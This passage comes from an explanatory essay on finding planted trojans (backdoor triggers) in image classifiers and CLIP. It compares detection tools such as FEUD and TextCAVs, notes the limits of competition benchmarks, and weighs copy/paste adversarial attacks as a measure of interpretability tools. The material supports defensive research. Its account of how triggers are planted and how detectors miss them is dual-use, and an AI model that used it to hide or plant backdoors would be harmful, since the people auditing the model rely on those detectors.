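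Moore and Shriver published the captions that their tool, FEUD, generated for each trojan. FEUD optimizes a patch, has CLIP describe it, and then uses an image generator to redraw it from the description. The captions named the clownfish, green star, fork and donut, and came close on the sandwich with "hamburger". They named none of the four styles. For the jaguar style, whose target was the dog breed "vizsla", the caption described a dog in the grass. For elephant skin, whose target was "ice cream", it described a plate of food with a banana. In these two cases, FEUD seems to have recovered typical content of the target class or its surroundings and missed the planted fault, even though it penalizes resemblance to the target.

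Nicolson's TextCAVs needs no pictures of the suspected trigger. A linear layer translates CLIP's embedding of a word such as "carrot" into a direction v in the activations of the network under study. The tool then calculates

sensitivity(word, class) = v(word) · gradient of logit(class)

which estimates how fast the class's logit would rise if the activations moved in that direction. According to *TextCAVs* (2024), testing a new idea takes only the text once the layer has been trained. This would suit the stronger design described above, since a researcher could rank hundreds of words, record the ranking as a prediction, and only then paste in the objects.

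Later trojan research has often had other aims. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) comes from a programme in which several teams worked on detecting trojans. A detector can be useful without showing what the trigger looks like. *DISTIL* (2025) warns that methods for reconstructing triggers can mistake ordinary adversarial patterns for planted triggers and raise false alarms on clean networks. The 2023 benchmark couldn't reveal this problem because every target class in it had a trojan.

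### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The natural-feature trojans give the best reason to think so. A network learns to associate forks with cicadas the same way it learns to associate forks with food, from labeled photographs that contain forks. The triggers also aren't ImageNet classes, so searching the usual test results wouldn't reveal them.

In other respects, planted faults are probably easier to find. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trojan tends to create an especially strong association. Targets are also chosen at random, so a trigger such as a fork stands out among the features of an unrelated class such as cicada. Natural copy/paste errors mostly occur between similar classes, where the cause is hard to separate from the features the classes share. Tagade and Rumbelow had this difficulty even with trojans. When they optimized pictures to maximize a class's logit,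 the class's ordinary features tended to crowd out the trigger.

The two entries that identified all four secret trojans, from Nicolson and Yun's team, had the further advantage of comparing the altered network with a clean one. Nicolson ranked words by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was. An engineer looking for natural faults has no clean copy. Another network trained on ImageNet would probably also associate cats with cartons, so the comparison would not reveal that fault.

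Entrants also knew that a fault existed and which class it led to. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* says that not all real faults will resemble trojans and calls the benchmark a basic sanity check. Failing this check seems to be good evidence against a tool, though the small number of trojans weakens that evidence. If a tool can't reveal a strong association with a fork, there is little reason to expect it to reveal a weak one. A tool that passes may still miss most natural faults.

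Researchers could measure the connection directly by collecting natural faults that passed a test with matched pastes, ranking the tools by how many of these faults each one finds, and comparing that ranking with the one from the trojans. With nine tools, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.7 to make chance an unlikely explanation. Feature-level adversaries did best on the trojans and also led to the traffic light example, but one tool and a handful of attacks are thin evidence.

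### Attacks as a measure of interpretability tools

On the podcast AXRP (2023), Stephen Casper agreed that he sees interpretability as a way of finding and fixing bugs in models. On this view, it makes sense to judge an interpretability tool by the attacks it leads to. Because an attack can fail, it tests a plausible explanation of a unit that might otherwise go unchallenged because nobody derived a prediction from it. An attack also uses unusual combinations of content, which a test set may not contain. Gandelsman and colleagues add that their attacks on CLIP need no optimization and little computing power, so other researchers could use them to compare interpretability techniques, on the principle that better understanding leads to better attacks.

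A better attack often doesn't come from better understanding. Optimized adversarial patches are much more effective than the activation atlas's pasted objects, but they explain much less. A brute-force search through a large enough collection of photographs could find strong copy/paste attacks with no explanation at all. Gandelsman and colleagues expect their success rates to rise as language models and image generators improve, which would happen even if their descriptions of CLIP's units stayed the same.

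The measure also leaves out much of what an explanation is for. A tool that correctly showed how a network recognizes whales by their skin and flukes would score zero unless this led to an error. On a network with few faults, every tool would score close to zero, so scores from different networks aren't comparable. Casper acknowledged to Filan, his interviewer, that many people have other motivations for interpretability research.

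Some of these problems disappear if researchers score the improvement that an explanation brings:

value of the explanation = success rate with it − success rate without it, for the same number of attempts

Gandelsman and colleagues came close to this when they ran their whole procedure with random units as a baseline, which keeps the generators the same. For copy/paste attacks, two groups of people could each choose ten objects to paste, one group using the tool's output and the other knowing only the names of the two classes. The second group would do fairly well on pairs like "envelope" and "carton", where people could think of a cat by common sense, so a tool should get little credit for having a cat in its output.

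Researchers could reward correct explanations by asking people to predict the outcomes of a fixed set of pastes, half of which have no effect. Someone who only expected the network to be fragile would get about half of them right. To do better, they would have to know which objects mislead the network and which ones it ignores.
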